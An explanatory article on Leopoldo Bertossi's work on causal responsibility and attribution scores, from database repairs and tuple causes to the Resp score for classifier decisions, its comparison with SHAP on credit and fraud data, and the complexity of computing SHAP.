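# Leopoldo Bertossi on causal and counterfactual explanations for classifiers

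## From repairing databases to explaining query answers

Explainable artificial intelligence is the field of computer science that studies the reasons behind the outputs of automated systems, especially systems that have learned from data and are hard to interpret. One common kind of explanation is an attribution score, which measures how much each piece of the input mattered for a particular output. Leopoldo Bertossi, a computer scientist, came to such scores from database theory, where he had long worked on databases that violate their own rules. He was a professor at Carleton University in Ottawa until 2019 and has been emeritus there since. He was a full professor at Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez in Chile until August 2022, then moved to SKEMA Business School in Montreal. In 2026 he is also an adjunct professor at Western University in Canada and a senior researcher at IMFD, a Chilean institute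 for research on the foundations of data.

Bertossi's standard example from machine learning is a refused loan. *Attribution-Scores and Causal Counterfactuals as Explanations in Artificial Intelligence* (Bertossi, 2023) describes a bank client as a record of his name, age, occupation, income and so on, such as John, 18, plumber, 70K. Each entry is a feature value, and the whole record is an entity. The bank feeds the entity to a classifier, a program that returns a label, here 1 for yes and 0 for no. John gets a 0 and asks why. One way to answer him is to change the record hypothetically and run the classifier again. Bertossi uses the same example in his lecture slides, *From Database Repairs to Causality in Databases and Beyond* (2022). He supposes that the client would have got the loan at 25 with everything else unchanged, which makes his age a cause of the refusal.

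We can ask which records in a database caused a query's answer, just as we ask which feature values caused a classifier's label. Bertossi and his co-authors first worked out much of their method for databases.

### Repairs and consistent answers

A relational database is a collection of tables, and a tuple is one row in a table. Most databases come with integrity constraints, which are rules the data should obey. *From Database Repairs to Causality in Databases and Beyond* (Bertossi, 2023) uses a small example with four tuples, P(a), P(e), Q(a,b) and R(a,c). P(x) could mean "store x has closed", Q(x,y) "store x supplies y" and R(x,z) "store x employs z". Two constraints then forbid a closed store from supplying or employing anyone. Store a violates both because it has closed but still supplies b and employs c.

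Denial constraints forbid certain combinations of tuples. Adding a tuple never removes a forbidden combination, so only deletions can restore consistency. Here one can delete P(a), or keep it and delete both Q(a,b) and R(a,c). Each option yields a subset repair, a consistent version of the database in which putting back any deleted tuple would violate a constraint again. Only the first is also a cardinality repair, meaning that no other repair deletes fewer tuples.

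The data don't determine which repair is the true one. In 1999, Marcelo Arenas, Bertossi and Jan Chomicki proposed accepting as consistent answers only those that hold in every repair. A query for closed stores in the database above then returns only e, because P(a) is missing from one of the two repairs. This approach is cautious and can require a lot of computation, since the number of repairs may grow exponentially with the size of the database.

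### Causes and their responsibility

The notion of cause comes separately from Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's theory of actual causation, which concerns why one particular thing happened, as opposed to general laws such as "smoking causes cancer". Its basic method is the counterfactual intervention, which means changing something hypothetically and seeing whether the outcome changes. In 2004, Hana Chockler and Halpern added a measure of degree, called responsibility. If a candidate wins a vote by 6 to 5, each supporter could have reversed the result alone. If she wins by 11 to 0, five other supporters would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so each supporter's responsibility falls to 1/6.

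Alexandra Meliou and co-authors brought these ideas to databases in 2010. Suppose a yes-or-no query is true in a database D. A tuple t is a counterfactual cause if deleting t alone makes the query false. It is an actual cause if there is a set Γ of other tuples, its contingency set, such that the query is still true after the deletion of Γ but becomes false once t goes too. The responsibility of t is

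1 / (1 + |Γ|), with Γ the smallest contingency set for t,

and 0 if t is not an actual cause. The user may declare some tuples exogenous, meaning that they are fixed background which no intervention may touch. Exogenous tuples can be neither causes nor members of contingency sets; all the others are endogenous.

Bertossi has several times used the example of a database D with eight tuples in two tables, most recently in *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations* (2026).

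Table S contains the tuples S(a), S(b), S(c) and S(d). Table R contains R(a,d), R(b,a), R(c,b) and R(e,f).

The query asks whether there are x and y with S(x), R(x,y) and S(y). With the reading that Bertossi gives to a similar query in his slides, S lists official stores and R records which store receives goods from which, so the question is whether any official store receives from another. It is true in three ways:

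- S(c), R(c,b), S(b)
- S(a), R(a,d), S(d)
- S(b), R(b,a), S(a)

No tuple occurs in all three combinations, so no single deletion makes the query false and there is no counterfactual cause. Deleting S(b) destroys the first and third combinations but leaves the second intact. If S(a) is deleted first, the first combination still keeps the query true, and then deleting S(b) makes it false. So {S(a)} is a contingency set of size one for S(b), which has responsibility 1/2. R(b,a) occurs only in the third combination, so deleting it makes the query false only if the other two are already destroyed. Those two share no tuple, so its contingency set has at least two members, for example S(c) and S(d), and its responsibility is 1/3. R(e,f) occurs in no combination, so its responsibility is 0.

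### The link between repairs and causes

Searching for contingency sets tuple by tuple is laborious. In *From Causes for Database Queries to Repairs and Model-Based Diagnosis and Back* (2015; journal version 2017), Bertossi and Salimi proved that these sets can be obtained from database repairs instead.

The first step is to negate the query, which turns "there are x and y with S(x), R(x,y) and S(y)" into the denial constraint "there are no such x and y". The database D violates this constraint because the query is true in D, so a repair of D is a version of the database in which the query is false.

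A minimal deletion set is a set of tuples whose removal restores consistency, while removing only some of them does not. Deleting every tuple in the set except one, t, leaves the constraint broken, so the query is still true. Then deleting t makes the query false. By definition, t is therefore an actual cause, with the rest of the deletion set as its contingency set. Conversely, a cause together with one of its smallest contingency sets always forms a minimal deletion set. Hence the responsibility of t is 1 divided by the size of the smallest minimal deletion set that contains t, or 0 if no minimal deletion set contains it.

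In the example a deletion set must take at least one tuple from each of the three combinations. There are nine minimal ones. Five have two members:

- {S(a), S(b)}
- {S(b), S(d)}
- {S(b), R(a,d)}
- {S(a), S(c)}
- {S(a), R(c,b)}

Each of the other four contains R(b,a), either S(c) or R(c,b), and either S(d) or R(a,d). These sets determine the scores. All four S tuples, R(c,b) and R(a,d) appear in a pair, so each has responsibility 1/2. R(b,a) appears only in triples, so it has responsibility 1/3, and R(e,f) appears in none of the sets.

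The set of deletions must be minimal because an unnecessary deletion doesn't help explain the query's answer. For example, deleting R(b,a) along with S(a) and S(b) would still make the query false, but deleting S(a) and S(b) is enough.

Bertossi and Salimi also proved the converse, that one can build every repair from causes and their contingency sets, and they connected both problems with consistency-based diagnosis, a method for finding faulty components. These connections let them carry algorithms and complexity results over from one field to another. All of these results assume a fixed query and a growing database. Meliou and co-authors had shown that finding the actual causes takes polynomial time for single conjunctive queries (those that ask for a combination of tuples, like the one above), and Bertossi and Salimi extended this to unions of such queries. Checking whether a proposed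 contingency set is minimal also takes polynomial time. But deciding whether a tuple's responsibility exceeds a given threshold is NP-complete in general, so no efficient method for all cases is known or expected.

Finding the smallest deletion set that contains t is a hitting-set problem. Given a family of sets, the task is to choose as few elements as possible so that every set contains at least one of them. However large the database, no set in this family has more elements than the query has conditions, which is three in the example. This bound allowed Bertossi and Salimi to obtain good approximation algorithms and a fixed-parameter result. The running time may grow steeply as the responsibility threshold gets smaller, but for any fixed threshold it stays polynomial in the size of the database. Users mostly want the tuples with high responsibility, so high thresholds are the more relevant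 case.

The definitions so far allow any endogenous tuple to be deleted, even if the resulting database breaks a rule the data should satisfy. Bertossi's 2023 survey of database causality, reporting joint work with Salimi, gives an example with one table of departments and their staff and another of courses. A query returns John as a teacher because of two computing courses, and each course tuple has responsibility 1/2 for that answer. If everyone on a department's staff list must teach one of its courses, deleting both courses also requires deleting John's staff entry, and the responsibility of each course tuple drops to 1/3. The staff entry is not itself a cause. With such rules, deciding whether a tuple is a cause can be NP-complete.

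### Ties, and a rival score

Responsibility can give equal scores to tuples that contribute unequally to a query answer, a weakness that Bertossi and his colleagues pointed out themselves. For example, a graph might have three routes from a to b, which are a direct edge, a two-edge route through c, and a three-edge route through d and e. The six edges are the tuples, and the query is whether a path from a to b exists. Disconnecting a from b requires deleting any one edge from each route, so every minimal deletion set has three members. All six edges therefore get responsibility 1/3, even though the direct edge connects a to b alone and an edge of the longest route needs two others to do so.

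Babak Salimi, Bertossi, Dan Suciu and Guy Van den Broeck proposed the causal-effect score in 2016 as an alternative. It treats each endogenous tuple as present with probability 1/2, independently of the rest. The score of a tuple t is the probability that the query is true with t present, minus the probability that it is true with t absent. For the direct edge, the first probability is 1. The second is the probability that at least one longer route is complete, 1 − (3/4)(7/8) = 11/32, so the score is 21/32, or 0.656. An edge of the two-edge route makes a difference only if its partner is present and both other routes are broken, so its score is (1/2)(1/2)(7/8) = 0.219. For an edge of the longest route, the score is (1/4)(1/2)(3/4) = 0.094. These scores match those in *Causality-Based Scores Alignment in Explainable Data Management* (Azúa and Bertossi, 2025).

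The coin-flip probabilities look arbitrary, an objection Bertossi also raises in his slides. Part of the reply is that Ester Livshits, Bertossi and co-authors proved that the score coincides with the Banzhaf index, an established measure of voting power. Azúa and Bertossi add that responsibility sometimes gives a more intuitive result than this score, and refer to Salimi's 2016 doctoral thesis for examples.

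Azúa and Bertossi studied whether the two scores rank tuples in the same order for conjunctive queries that mention no table twice. They proved that the rankings agree on every database if all the conditions in the query contain exactly the same variables, or if no two conditions share a variable. They also proved that for every other query of this kind, the rankings differ on some database with exogenous tuples.

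Two scores "agree" here if they never rank two tuples in opposite orders. Ties are allowed, so a score that gives every tuple the same number agrees with any other score, and the path example counts as agreement. The theorem therefore does not address the original complaint, which was about ties. It also does not settle the question for queries that use a table twice, such as the query about stores.

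The negative half has a further problem in its base case, which is the query R(x,y), S(x) on the tuples R(a,a), R(a,b), R(b,a), S(a) and S(b), with S(a) exogenous. Azúa and Bertossi list causal effects of 0.375 for R(a,a) and 0.125 for R(b,a), and responsibilities of 1/3 and 1/2, which reverses the order. But R(b,a) has a responsibility of 1/2 only if S(a) can be deleted, and their own definition forbids deleting an exogenous tuple. Otherwise, R(a,a) and R(a,b) must both be deleted before deleting R(b,a) changes the answer, so R(b,a) also has a responsibility of 1/3 and there is no reversal. No database produces a reversal for this query, because a tuple that needs more deletions always has the smaller causal effect. The dividing line is therefore misplaced for at least this query. A reversal does occur for the query R(x), S(x,y), T(y), for which the paper gives a database of fourteen endogenous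 tuples where R(e) has a higher responsibility than T(b) (1/3 against 1/4) but a lower causal effect (roughly 0.13 against 0.19).

### Tuples that suffice

Another response to the path example is to measure how sufficient a tuple is. Responsibility measures how necessary it is, based on what else must be removed before its absence matters. In *Sufficient Explanations in Databases and their Connections to Database Repairs*, Bertossi and Pardal (2025) ask what else must be present for the tuple to make the query true. A tuple's sufficiency degree is 1 divided by the size of the smallest set that contains it and makes the query true, with every tuple in the set needed. The direct edge gets 1, each edge of the middle route gets 1/2 and each edge of the longest route gets 1/3, which is the order one would expect.

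On the store database, however, the sufficiency degree is the score that does not distinguish between tuples. All three combinations have three members, so every tuple in them gets 1/3. The table compares the three scores for both examples. The causal effects for the store database follow from the definition, as they do for the path.

| Tuples | Responsibility | Causal effect | Sufficiency degree |
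|---|---|---|---|
| Stores: S(a), S(b) | 1/2 | 0.359 | 1/3 |
| Stores: S(c), S(d), R(c,b), R(a,d) | 1/2 | 0.172 | 1/3 |
| Stores: R(b,a) | 1/3 | 0.141 | 1/3 |
| Stores: R(e,f) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Path: direct edge | 1/3 | 0.656 | 1 |
| Path: two-edge route | 1/3 | 0.219 | 1/2 |
| Path: three-edge route | 1/3 | 0.094 | 1/3 |

Repairs are also useful for sufficiency. Bertossi and Pardal define the repair core as the set of tuples that every repair keeps, and show that a tuple lies in the core exactly when its responsibility is 0, in which case it belongs to no minimal sufficient set either. In the store example, the core is R(e,f). For conjunctive queries that mention no table twice, they compute the core in polynomial time without listing the repairs, then use it to find a smallest sufficient set for any tuple outside the core. This is useful for finding explanations but less so for ranking tuples,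 because if all tuples are endogenous, each minimal sufficient set for such a query has exactly one tuple per condition, and every tuple outside the core gets the same degree.

Bienvenu, Figueira and Lafourcade (2025), in *Shapley Revisited*, doubt that there is a single correct measure. They mainly criticize a score that Livshits, Bertossi and co-authors had obtained by applying the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among players, to tuples. This score is intractable to compute exactly even for some very simple queries. The Shapley value is usually defended as the only rule that satisfies four axioms, but Bienvenu and colleagues argue that only two of these remain clearly desirable when translated from games to yes-or-no queries. Their own measures give each minimal sufficient set a weight that depends on its size, and score a tuple by adding up the weights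 of the sets that contain it. For all unions of conjunctive queries, this takes polynomial time in the size of the database. In the store example, such a measure ranks S(a) and S(b), which occur in two combinations each, above the other five relevant tuples, while their responsibility scores do not set them apart in this way. But it gives R(b,a) and S(c) the same score, although their responsibility differs. The same group has since studied queries with negation in *Responsibility Measures for Conjunctive Queries with Negation* (Bienvenu, Figueira and Lafourcade, 2026).

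### From tuples to values

Deleting whole tuples differs from John's loan example, in which we imagine a different age instead of deleting it. *Attribution-Scores in Data Management and Explainable Machine Learning* (Bertossi 2023) comes closer to that example by treating single values as causes. The intervention replaces a value with a null, which matches nothing. For example, the store query is true on the database R(a,b), R(c,d), R(b,b), S(a), S(b) and S(c). Replacing the b in S(b) with a null is enough to make the query false, so that value has responsibility 1. Replacing the second value of R(a,b) makes the query false only if the second value of R(b,b) is also replaced, so each of these values has responsibility 1/2.

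If values can only be replaced with null, each has one alternative, but an age has many, and perhaps only one of them would change the outcome. Plain responsibility gives the same score whether one alternative changes the outcome or all of them do. In 2020, Bertossi and his co-authors addressed this problem by averaging over the alternatives, which is the starting point of their Resp score for classifiers.

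## A responsibility score for classifier decisions

*Causality-based Explanation of Classification Outcomes* (Bertossi, Li and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem of many-valued features with Alice, a customer whose loan application a bank has refused. A clerk looks through millions of past customers and finds one who got the loan and differed from Alice only in being born in Luxembourg. Changing Alice's birthplace to Luxembourg would therefore reverse the decision, so her birthplace is a counterfactual cause with responsibility 1, the highest possible. But it is a poor explanation, because the bank also refused almost everyone else who differed from Alice only in birthplace.

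### Averaging over the alternatives

Bertossi and his co-authors replace the question "does some other value change the label?" with "how often would a randomly drawn value change it?" In their paper 1 stands for the bad outcome, so a refusal is 1 and an approval is 0, the reverse of the labels in John's case. For an entity e with label 1 and a feature F, they define

COUNTER(e, F) = 1 − E[L], where F is drawn at random and all other features stay as in e.

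Here L is the label and E[L] is its expected value, the average weighted by how common each value of F is. Suppose one customer in a thousand was born in Luxembourg and no other birthplace would have got Alice the loan. Her birthplace then scores 0.001. If 40% of customers have an income that would have got her the loan, her income scores 0.4.

The random draw can also return the value the entity already has, which leaves the label at 1. COUNTER therefore can't exceed the share of the population that has a different value. If 90% of customers have the same employment status as Alice, that feature scores at most 0.1, even if every alternative would reverse the refusal.

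COUNTER is zero for every feature when no single change helps. The paper uses contingency sets for these cases. Suppose Alice is 30, and lenders have recently made several inquiries into her credit history. Setting the inquiries to zero would not get her the loan at 30, but it would if she were 35. The number of inquiries is then an actual cause, with her age as the contingency.

In general, let Γ be a set of features other than F, and let e′ be the entity after the features in Γ have taken some new values w. As with tuples, the contingency alone must leave the label at 1. The score of F for this contingency is

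Resp(e, F, Γ, w) = COUNTER(e′, F) / (1 + |Γ|).

The overall Resp score comes from a search:

1. Start with Γ empty. If COUNTER(e, F) is above zero, that is the Resp score.
2. Otherwise, try every permitted change to one other feature, and divide the resulting COUNTER scores by 2.
3. If these are all zero, try changes to two other features and divide by 3, and so on.
4. Stop at the first size of Γ that gives a score above zero, and take the highest score found at that size.

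The 2020 definition takes the maximum over the new values w. In his 2023 survey, Bertossi makes explicit that the maximum also ranges over all contingency sets of the smallest size.

The stopping rule can give a feature that changes the label by itself a lower score than one that needs another feature to change first. Suppose a feature has twenty equally common values, only one of which changes the label by itself. Its Resp score is 1/20, or 0.05. A second feature never changes the label alone, but after one other feature changes, half of its values do. Its score is 0.5/2 = 0.25, five times as high, although plain responsibility would rank the first feature higher (1 against 1/2). A feature's score can also fall when it gains the ability to change the label alone. If the classifier changed so that one in twenty of the second feature's values reversed the decision unaided, the search would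 stop at the empty set and the score would drop from 0.25 to 0.05.

### SHAP and a worked comparison

The main rival is the SHAP score, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee proposed in 2017. It applies the Shapley value to features. Imagine that all the feature values of e are hidden, so that the best estimate of its label is the population average E[L]. Someone then reveals the values one at a time in some order π, and the estimate moves step by step from E[L] to the actual label L(e). The contribution of F in that order is the change when its value appears. SHAP averages this contribution over all n! orders of the n features:

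SHAP(e, F) = (1/n!) Σ_π ( E[L | F and the features before it are as in e] − E[L | the features before it are as in e] ).

The steps in each order add up to L(e) − E[L], so the SHAP scores of all features also add up to that amount. Bertossi and colleagues found that SHAP contains their own COUNTER score, divided by n, as one of its parts, because F comes last in one of every n orders and its contribution there is exactly COUNTER(e, F). The other parts of SHAP have no counterpart in Resp.

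A small classifier from Bertossi's surveys shows the difference. It has three binary features and returns 1 if (x1 or x2) and (x2 or x3) holds. Five of the eight possible entities get label 1, so E[L] = 5/8 if all eight are equally likely. The entity (1,1,1) has label 1 and keeps it if any single value changes to 0. But if x2 is already 0, changing x1 or x3 makes the label 0, and if x1 is already 0, changing x2 does too. Each feature value therefore needs one other value to change first, so its plain responsibility is 1/2. Its Resp score is half of that, 1/4, because a random draw returns the original value half the time.

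The SHAP score of x2 is its average contribution over the six orders in which the features can be revealed. In the two orders where x2 comes first, revealing x2 = 1 makes the label certain and raises the estimate from 5/8 to 1, a contribution of 3/8. In the two where it comes second, the estimate rises from 3/4 to 1, a contribution of 1/4. When it comes last, the label is already certain, so it contributes nothing. The average is (3/8 + 3/8 + 1/4 + 1/4)/6 = 5/24. The same calculation gives 2/24 for each of the other two features, and the three scores sum to 9/24, which equals 1 − 5/8 as required. The table adds a second entity, (1,0,1), which also has label 1.

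| Entity | Feature value | Plain responsibility | Resp | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1,1) | x1 = 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 2/24 |
| (1,1,1) | x2 = 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 5/24 |
| (1,1,1) | x3 = 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 2/24 |
| (1,0,1) | x1 = 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 7/24 |
| (1,0,1) | x2 = 0 | 0 | 0 | −5/24 |
| (1,0,1) | x3 = 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 7/24 |

For (1,1,1), SHAP scores x2 highest because x2 satisfies both halves of the formula by itself. Resp scores all three features equally, because it depends only on the best of the smallest contingencies and each feature must change together with one other to reverse the decision. However, the Resp scores in this table show how many changes a reversal takes, with 1/2 meaning one and 1/4 meaning two. SHAP scores don't show this, since x1 = 1 has a positive score for (1,1,1) even though changing it alone doesn't reverse the decision.

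The negative SHAP score for x2 = 0 in the second entity means that this value made label 1 less likely. Its Resp score is 0 because changing x2 cannot turn that entity's label to 0, either alone or together with permitted changes to other features. Bertossi and colleagues also saw negative SHAP scores in their experiments, and stress that SHAP has no causal meaning.

### Which population?

Both scores need a probability distribution over entities, but a bank has only a sample of its customers. The 2020 paper considers two ways to build a distribution from a sample. The product distribution draws each feature independently, with the frequencies found in the sample. It covers every combination of values but loses all correlations between features. The empirical distribution is the sample itself, so it keeps the correlations but gives probability zero to any combination not in the sample.

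Under the product distribution, COUNTER needs at most one call to the classifier for each value of the feature, while computing SHAP exactly is intractable in general. Under the empirical distribution, the authors could compute SHAP for up to 30 features, because their algorithm stops adding features to a set once all the matching records have the same label. Resp, however, becomes almost useless, because a score above zero with an empty Γ requires the sample to contain a customer who differs from the new one in exactly one feature and received the other label. Alice's clerk found such a customer, but a sample with many features hardly ever contains one.

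The paper proves a bound. Let the sample contain N entities, let |D_j| be the number of values of feature j, and draw a new entity uniformly from all possible combinations. The probability that any feature has a non-zero Resp score with a contingency set of at most c features is no more than

N (1 + Σ|D_j|)^(c+1) / Π|D_j|.

With 30 features of ten values each, 10,000 entities and c = 8, this bound comes to about 2 in 10,000 (the paper has 2·10⁻⁵, a misprint). An explanation that needs more than eight accompanying changes is of little use. The bound does not apply directly to real customers, because they are not spread uniformly over all combinations and resemble one another more than random draws do. But near-copies should still be rare with 30 features.

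The authors therefore computed Resp under the product distribution and SHAP under the empirical one. They say they had to do this because of their results, and they call for more realistic distributions that are still tractable.

### The credit-risk experiment

The first test used data from a public challenge by FICO, the American credit-scoring company, on explaining credit-risk assessments. The data describe 10,459 applicants by 23 features, and the label is 1 if the applicant will make a payment more than 90 days late. Bertossi and colleagues removed 588 applicants with no recorded values and kept 1,975 for testing. Their classifier marked 1,020 of these as high risk, and they tried to explain those decisions. They allowed contingency sets of at most one feature, which left 101 decisions without a Resp explanation.

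For comparison, they used an explanation method that Chaofan Chen and co-authors had designed along with their model for the challenge. The model sorts the features into ten groups, called subscales, such as "delinquency". A logistic regression computes a risk for each subscale, and another combines the ten risks into one. The "FICO explanation" takes the two subscales that contribute most, then up to two features from each. Unlike Resp and SHAP, it uses the model's internal weights. The published description lacked the detail needed to reproduce the model exactly, so Bertossi and colleagues re-implemented it, using non-overlapping value ranges where the original ranges overlap.

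The table compares the top four features under each method. The Jaccard coefficient is the number of features two sets share divided by the number that occur in either set. The last row is a reference value calculated for this report from the number of features alone.

| Comparison | Average Jaccard | Cases with at least one common feature |
|---|---|---|
| FICO and Resp | 0.276 | 86.8% |
| FICO and SHAP | 0.213 | 88.5% |
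| Resp and SHAP | 0.263 | not given |
| Two random sets of four out of 23 | 0.106 | 56% |

In their introduction, the authors call Resp "very close" to the FICO explanation. The agreement is clearly better than chance, but the overlap of 0.276 is lower than that of two four-feature sets that share only two features (0.333). SHAP does slightly better than Resp on the share of cases with a feature in common with the FICO explanation. This comparison is unfair to Resp because the 101 cases without an explanation count against it. Among the other 919, Resp and the FICO explanation share a feature about 96% of the time.

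Bertossi and his coauthors examined why the methods disagree. ExternalRiskEstimate, a risk score from an outside source, is the second most frequent top feature under Resp but never comes first in the FICO explanation. One applicant had an ExternalRiskEstimate of 61. Raising it to 81 changes the label, but no change to either of the two features that the FICO explanation ranks higher would do so. Those two rank higher because they belong to the delinquency subscale, which as a whole contributes more to the risk. The FICO method uses only the weights attached to the applicant's present values, so it does not account for how much the weight of ExternalRiskEstimate would fall at 81. This is a good argument for counterfactual scores if the applicant wants to know what would have changed the decision.

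Resp and the FICO explanation rank the number of months since the last credit inquiry first more often than any other feature, but it never has the highest SHAP score. Bertossi and colleagues attribute this to the empirical distribution. Good and bad outcomes are about equally common at each value of this feature, so revealing it first hardly changes the estimate. Revealing it late adds nothing, because by then no matching customers are left. The researchers conjecture that a richer distribution would remove the effect, but their appendix gives some reason to doubt this. KernelSHAP, a common approximation that fills in hidden features from background records without requiring exact matches, also rarely ranks this feature first.

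The paper concludes that Resp "can provide similar or better quality". The experiment can't establish this. Resp and SHAP used different distributions as well as different definitions, so either could explain the difference in results. The benchmark was a reconstruction, and the authors treat agreement with it as a success for Resp and disagreement as a fault of the benchmark. They also count the greater variation in Resp's top features between applicants as an advantage, but it is one only if it reflects real differences between cases. No applicants or loan officers judged the explanations. The authors point out that no accepted benchmark for explanations exists and that SHAP still needs testing on richer distributions.

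### Sensitivity to bucketing

The second test, on credit card fraud, used data on 284,807 transactions with 30 numerical features. The explanations covered the 846 test transactions that a logistic regression labelled as fraud. Because such precise values almost never repeat, the authors sorted them into buckets holding equal numbers of transactions and varied the number of buckets.

The most frequent top features under Resp stayed much the same between 10 and 500 buckets. Computing the scores for all 846 transactions took less than 4 minutes with 10 buckets and around 11 hours with 500. SHAP did not finish within 24 hours with 100 buckets, but took over 16 hours with 500 and 17 minutes with 8,000. Finer buckets made SHAP faster but less informative, because fewer transactions matched on any value and the top features spread out more evenly. The test supports the claim that Resp is robust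 to bucketing, but it is weaker evidence about which score is more robust, because the two scores' results overlap only at 500 buckets.

At that setting the top-four sets again overlapped little, with a Jaccard coefficient of 0.22. The main text says that 85% of the sets share at least two features, but this is impossible, since the coefficient would then be at least 0.28. The appendix says that 84% share one or two features, which is more plausible.

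### Later scores and criticisms

The definition has not changed since. In 2026, Bertossi still refers readers to the 2020 paper for features with more than two values and notes that computing responsibility is intractable even for binary features. Several other groups have developed related scores.

The score closest to COUNTER is the responsiveness score in *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024). In 2020, Berk Ustun had told Bertossi and his co-authors that their work was connected to recourse, meaning a person's ability to obtain a better decision. The responsiveness score is the share of possible changes to a feature that lead to the desired label. It counts only changes the person could actually make, so age is excluded, and it leaves out the feature's present value. The paper abbreviates it as RESP, but the score does not use contingency sets. On a version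 of the FICO data with a logistic regression, 41.0% of refused applicants could reverse the decision by changing one feature, 36.8% needed to change at least two, and 22.2% could not reverse it. In 77.3% of cases, none of the four features with the highest SHAP scores could reverse the decision by itself.

These figures support the use of contingency sets, because a score limited to single changes cannot explain the decisions for the 36.8%. They also show a weakness of Resp as advice, since it counts changes that nobody can make. Cheon and colleagues found another problem, which affects any score that identifies a feature but not the value to change it to. On a different loan dataset, one applicant with a monthly income of 4,100 could get approval by changing income alone, but only by reducing it by at least 581. Someone told only that income mattered would probably try to raise it.

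Hana Chockler, who defined responsibility with Halpern in 2004, has applied it to images. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) presents ReX, a black-box tool that produced the smallest explanations in the paper's comparison with other tools. According to *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026), ReX divides an image into four parts, covers every combination of parts with a fixed value, usually 0, and checks which combinations keep the label. It then repeats this on smaller regions. The pixels that occur most often in label-preserving combinations receive the most responsibility. Each region is either visible or covered, so the problem of many values does not arise.

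*Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions* (Yaacov, Blake and Chockler, 2026) estimates how responsible each event in a business process, such as a patient's path through a hospital, is for a prediction about that process. Yaacov, Blake and Chockler object to treating events as independent, so they draw alternative sequences from a simulator that has learned which sequences occur. They leave out contingency sets, and this omission can overestimate some scores. Across 22 datasets, they report shorter and more stable explanations than those from SHAP and LIME, a method that fits a simple model around the case. Their results for a neural network support this mainly for LIME, whose explanations were longer on 21 datasets. SHAP ran out of memory on 12 datasets. Of the other ten, the responsibility method gave shorter explanations on six and more stable ones on five.

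*Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (Biradar, Izza and colleagues, 2023) starts from sufficiency instead. Its "Responsibility index" is the counterpart for classifiers of Bertossi and Pardal's sufficiency degree, with feature values that guarantee the label in place of tuples that make a query true. For (1,1,1) in the example above, x2 = 1 guarantees the label alone and gets 1, while x1 = 1 and x3 = 1 guarantee it only together and get 1/2 each. Resp does not make this distinction. The paper also proves that the index is the only score of its kind to satisfy five axioms, one of which gives 0 to any value that belongs to no minimal sufficient set. SHAP violates this axiom because it gives −5/24 to x2 = 0 in the second entity.

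Biradar and colleagues tested the index on a classifier designed to hide its use of race from SHAP. It classified realistic defendants by race but switched to irrelevant features whenever an input looked artificial, as many of the inputs that SHAP generates do. The index ranked race first for 94.6% of defendants, while SHAP did so for 41.6%. Computing the index requires access to the model's structure and a list of all minimal sufficient sets, which can take a great deal of computation. Resp needs only inputs and outputs, but like SHAP, it runs the classifier on invented cases. Its first step changes only one value, so those cases may look realistic enough to reveal the use of race, but the experiment did not include Resp.

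## Computing SHAP scores and testing their dependence on the population

Computing SHAP scores directly from their definition requires the expected label for every set of revealed features, and 30 features give more than a billion such sets. Knowing the classifier's formula does not help in general, because the SHAP scores could be used to solve a hard counting problem.

The scores of an entity e add up to L(e) − E[L]. If all 2^n entities are equally likely, E[L] is the number of entities with label 1 divided by 2^n. Rearranging gives

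number of entities with label 1 = 2^n × (L(e) − sum of the SHAP scores of e).

For the three-feature classifier (x1 or x2) and (x2 or x3), the scores of (1,1,1) sum to 9/24, or 3/8. The formula gives 8 × (1 − 3/8) = 5, which is the right count. A method for computing SHAP scores can therefore be used to count the inputs that make a formula true. This counting task is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem of counting solutions that a computer can check quickly. NP-complete problems are the hardest yes-or-no questions for which a computer can quickly check the evidence for a "yes". Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for either kind of problem.

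### Circuits that make SHAP easy

Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2021), in *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations*, identified a large class of classifiers for which SHAP takes only polynomial time. Bertossi is one of the four authors. They work with Boolean circuits, which compute a label by passing 0s and 1s through AND, OR and NOT gates, and they impose two conditions:

- The circuit is decomposable if the inputs of an AND gate never share a feature.
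- It is deterministic if no entity makes two inputs of the same OR gate true.

The formula (x1 or x2) and (x2 or x3) is not decomposable, because x2 occurs on both sides of the "and". We can rewrite it as x2 or (x1 and x3), which is decomposable but not deterministic, since (1,1,1) makes both sides of the "or" true. A third version, x2 or (not x2 and x1 and x3), is both decomposable and deterministic. We can then multiply probabilities at the AND gate, because its inputs are independent, and add them at the OR gate, because its inputs cannot both be true. With equally likely values, this gives 1/2 + 1/8 = 5/8, the expected label.

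SHAP needs such an expected value for every set of revealed features. The algorithm avoids listing the sets by grouping them by size. For each gate and each number k, it stores the sum of the gate's expected values over all sets of k revealed features. It works upwards from the inputs. For an OR gate, it adds the sums of the two inputs, after an adjustment if they involve different features. For an AND gate, it multiplies the inputs' sums for every way of splitting k between them and adds the products. For a NOT gate, it subtracts the input's sum from the number of sets of size k.

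To score a feature x, the algorithm does this once with x fixed at 1 and once with x fixed at 0. If the results at the output are γ_k and δ_k, and p(x) is the probability that x is 1, then

SHAP(e, x) = (e(x) − p(x)) × Σ_k [k!(n − k − 1)!/n!] (γ_k − δ_k).

For x2 in the entity (1,1,1), fixing x2 at 1 makes the label always 1, so γ is the number of sets of each size: 1, 2, 1. Fixing x2 at 0 reduces the label to "x1 and x3", for which δ is 1/4, 1, 1. The weights are 1/3, 1/6 and 1/3, so the weighted sum of the differences γ − δ is 1/4 + 1/6 = 5/12. Multiplying by 1 − 1/2 gives 5/24, the score found earlier by going through all the orders.

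The result covers decision trees, in which an entity can follow only one path, and several kinds of decision diagram. It holds for any product distribution, and the 2023 journal version extends it to features with more than two values. Scott Lundberg and co-authors had published a polynomial-time algorithm for decision trees in 2020, but Guy Van den Broeck and co-authors found it was incorrect.

Neither decomposability nor determinism is enough alone. Because "A and B" is equivalent to "not (not A or not B)", one can quickly replace every AND gate in a circuit with OR and NOT gates. The resulting circuit is decomposable because only AND gates can violate that condition. Replacing the OR gates in the same way makes a circuit deterministic. A fast method that required only one of these properties would therefore work for all circuits and solve the counting problem.

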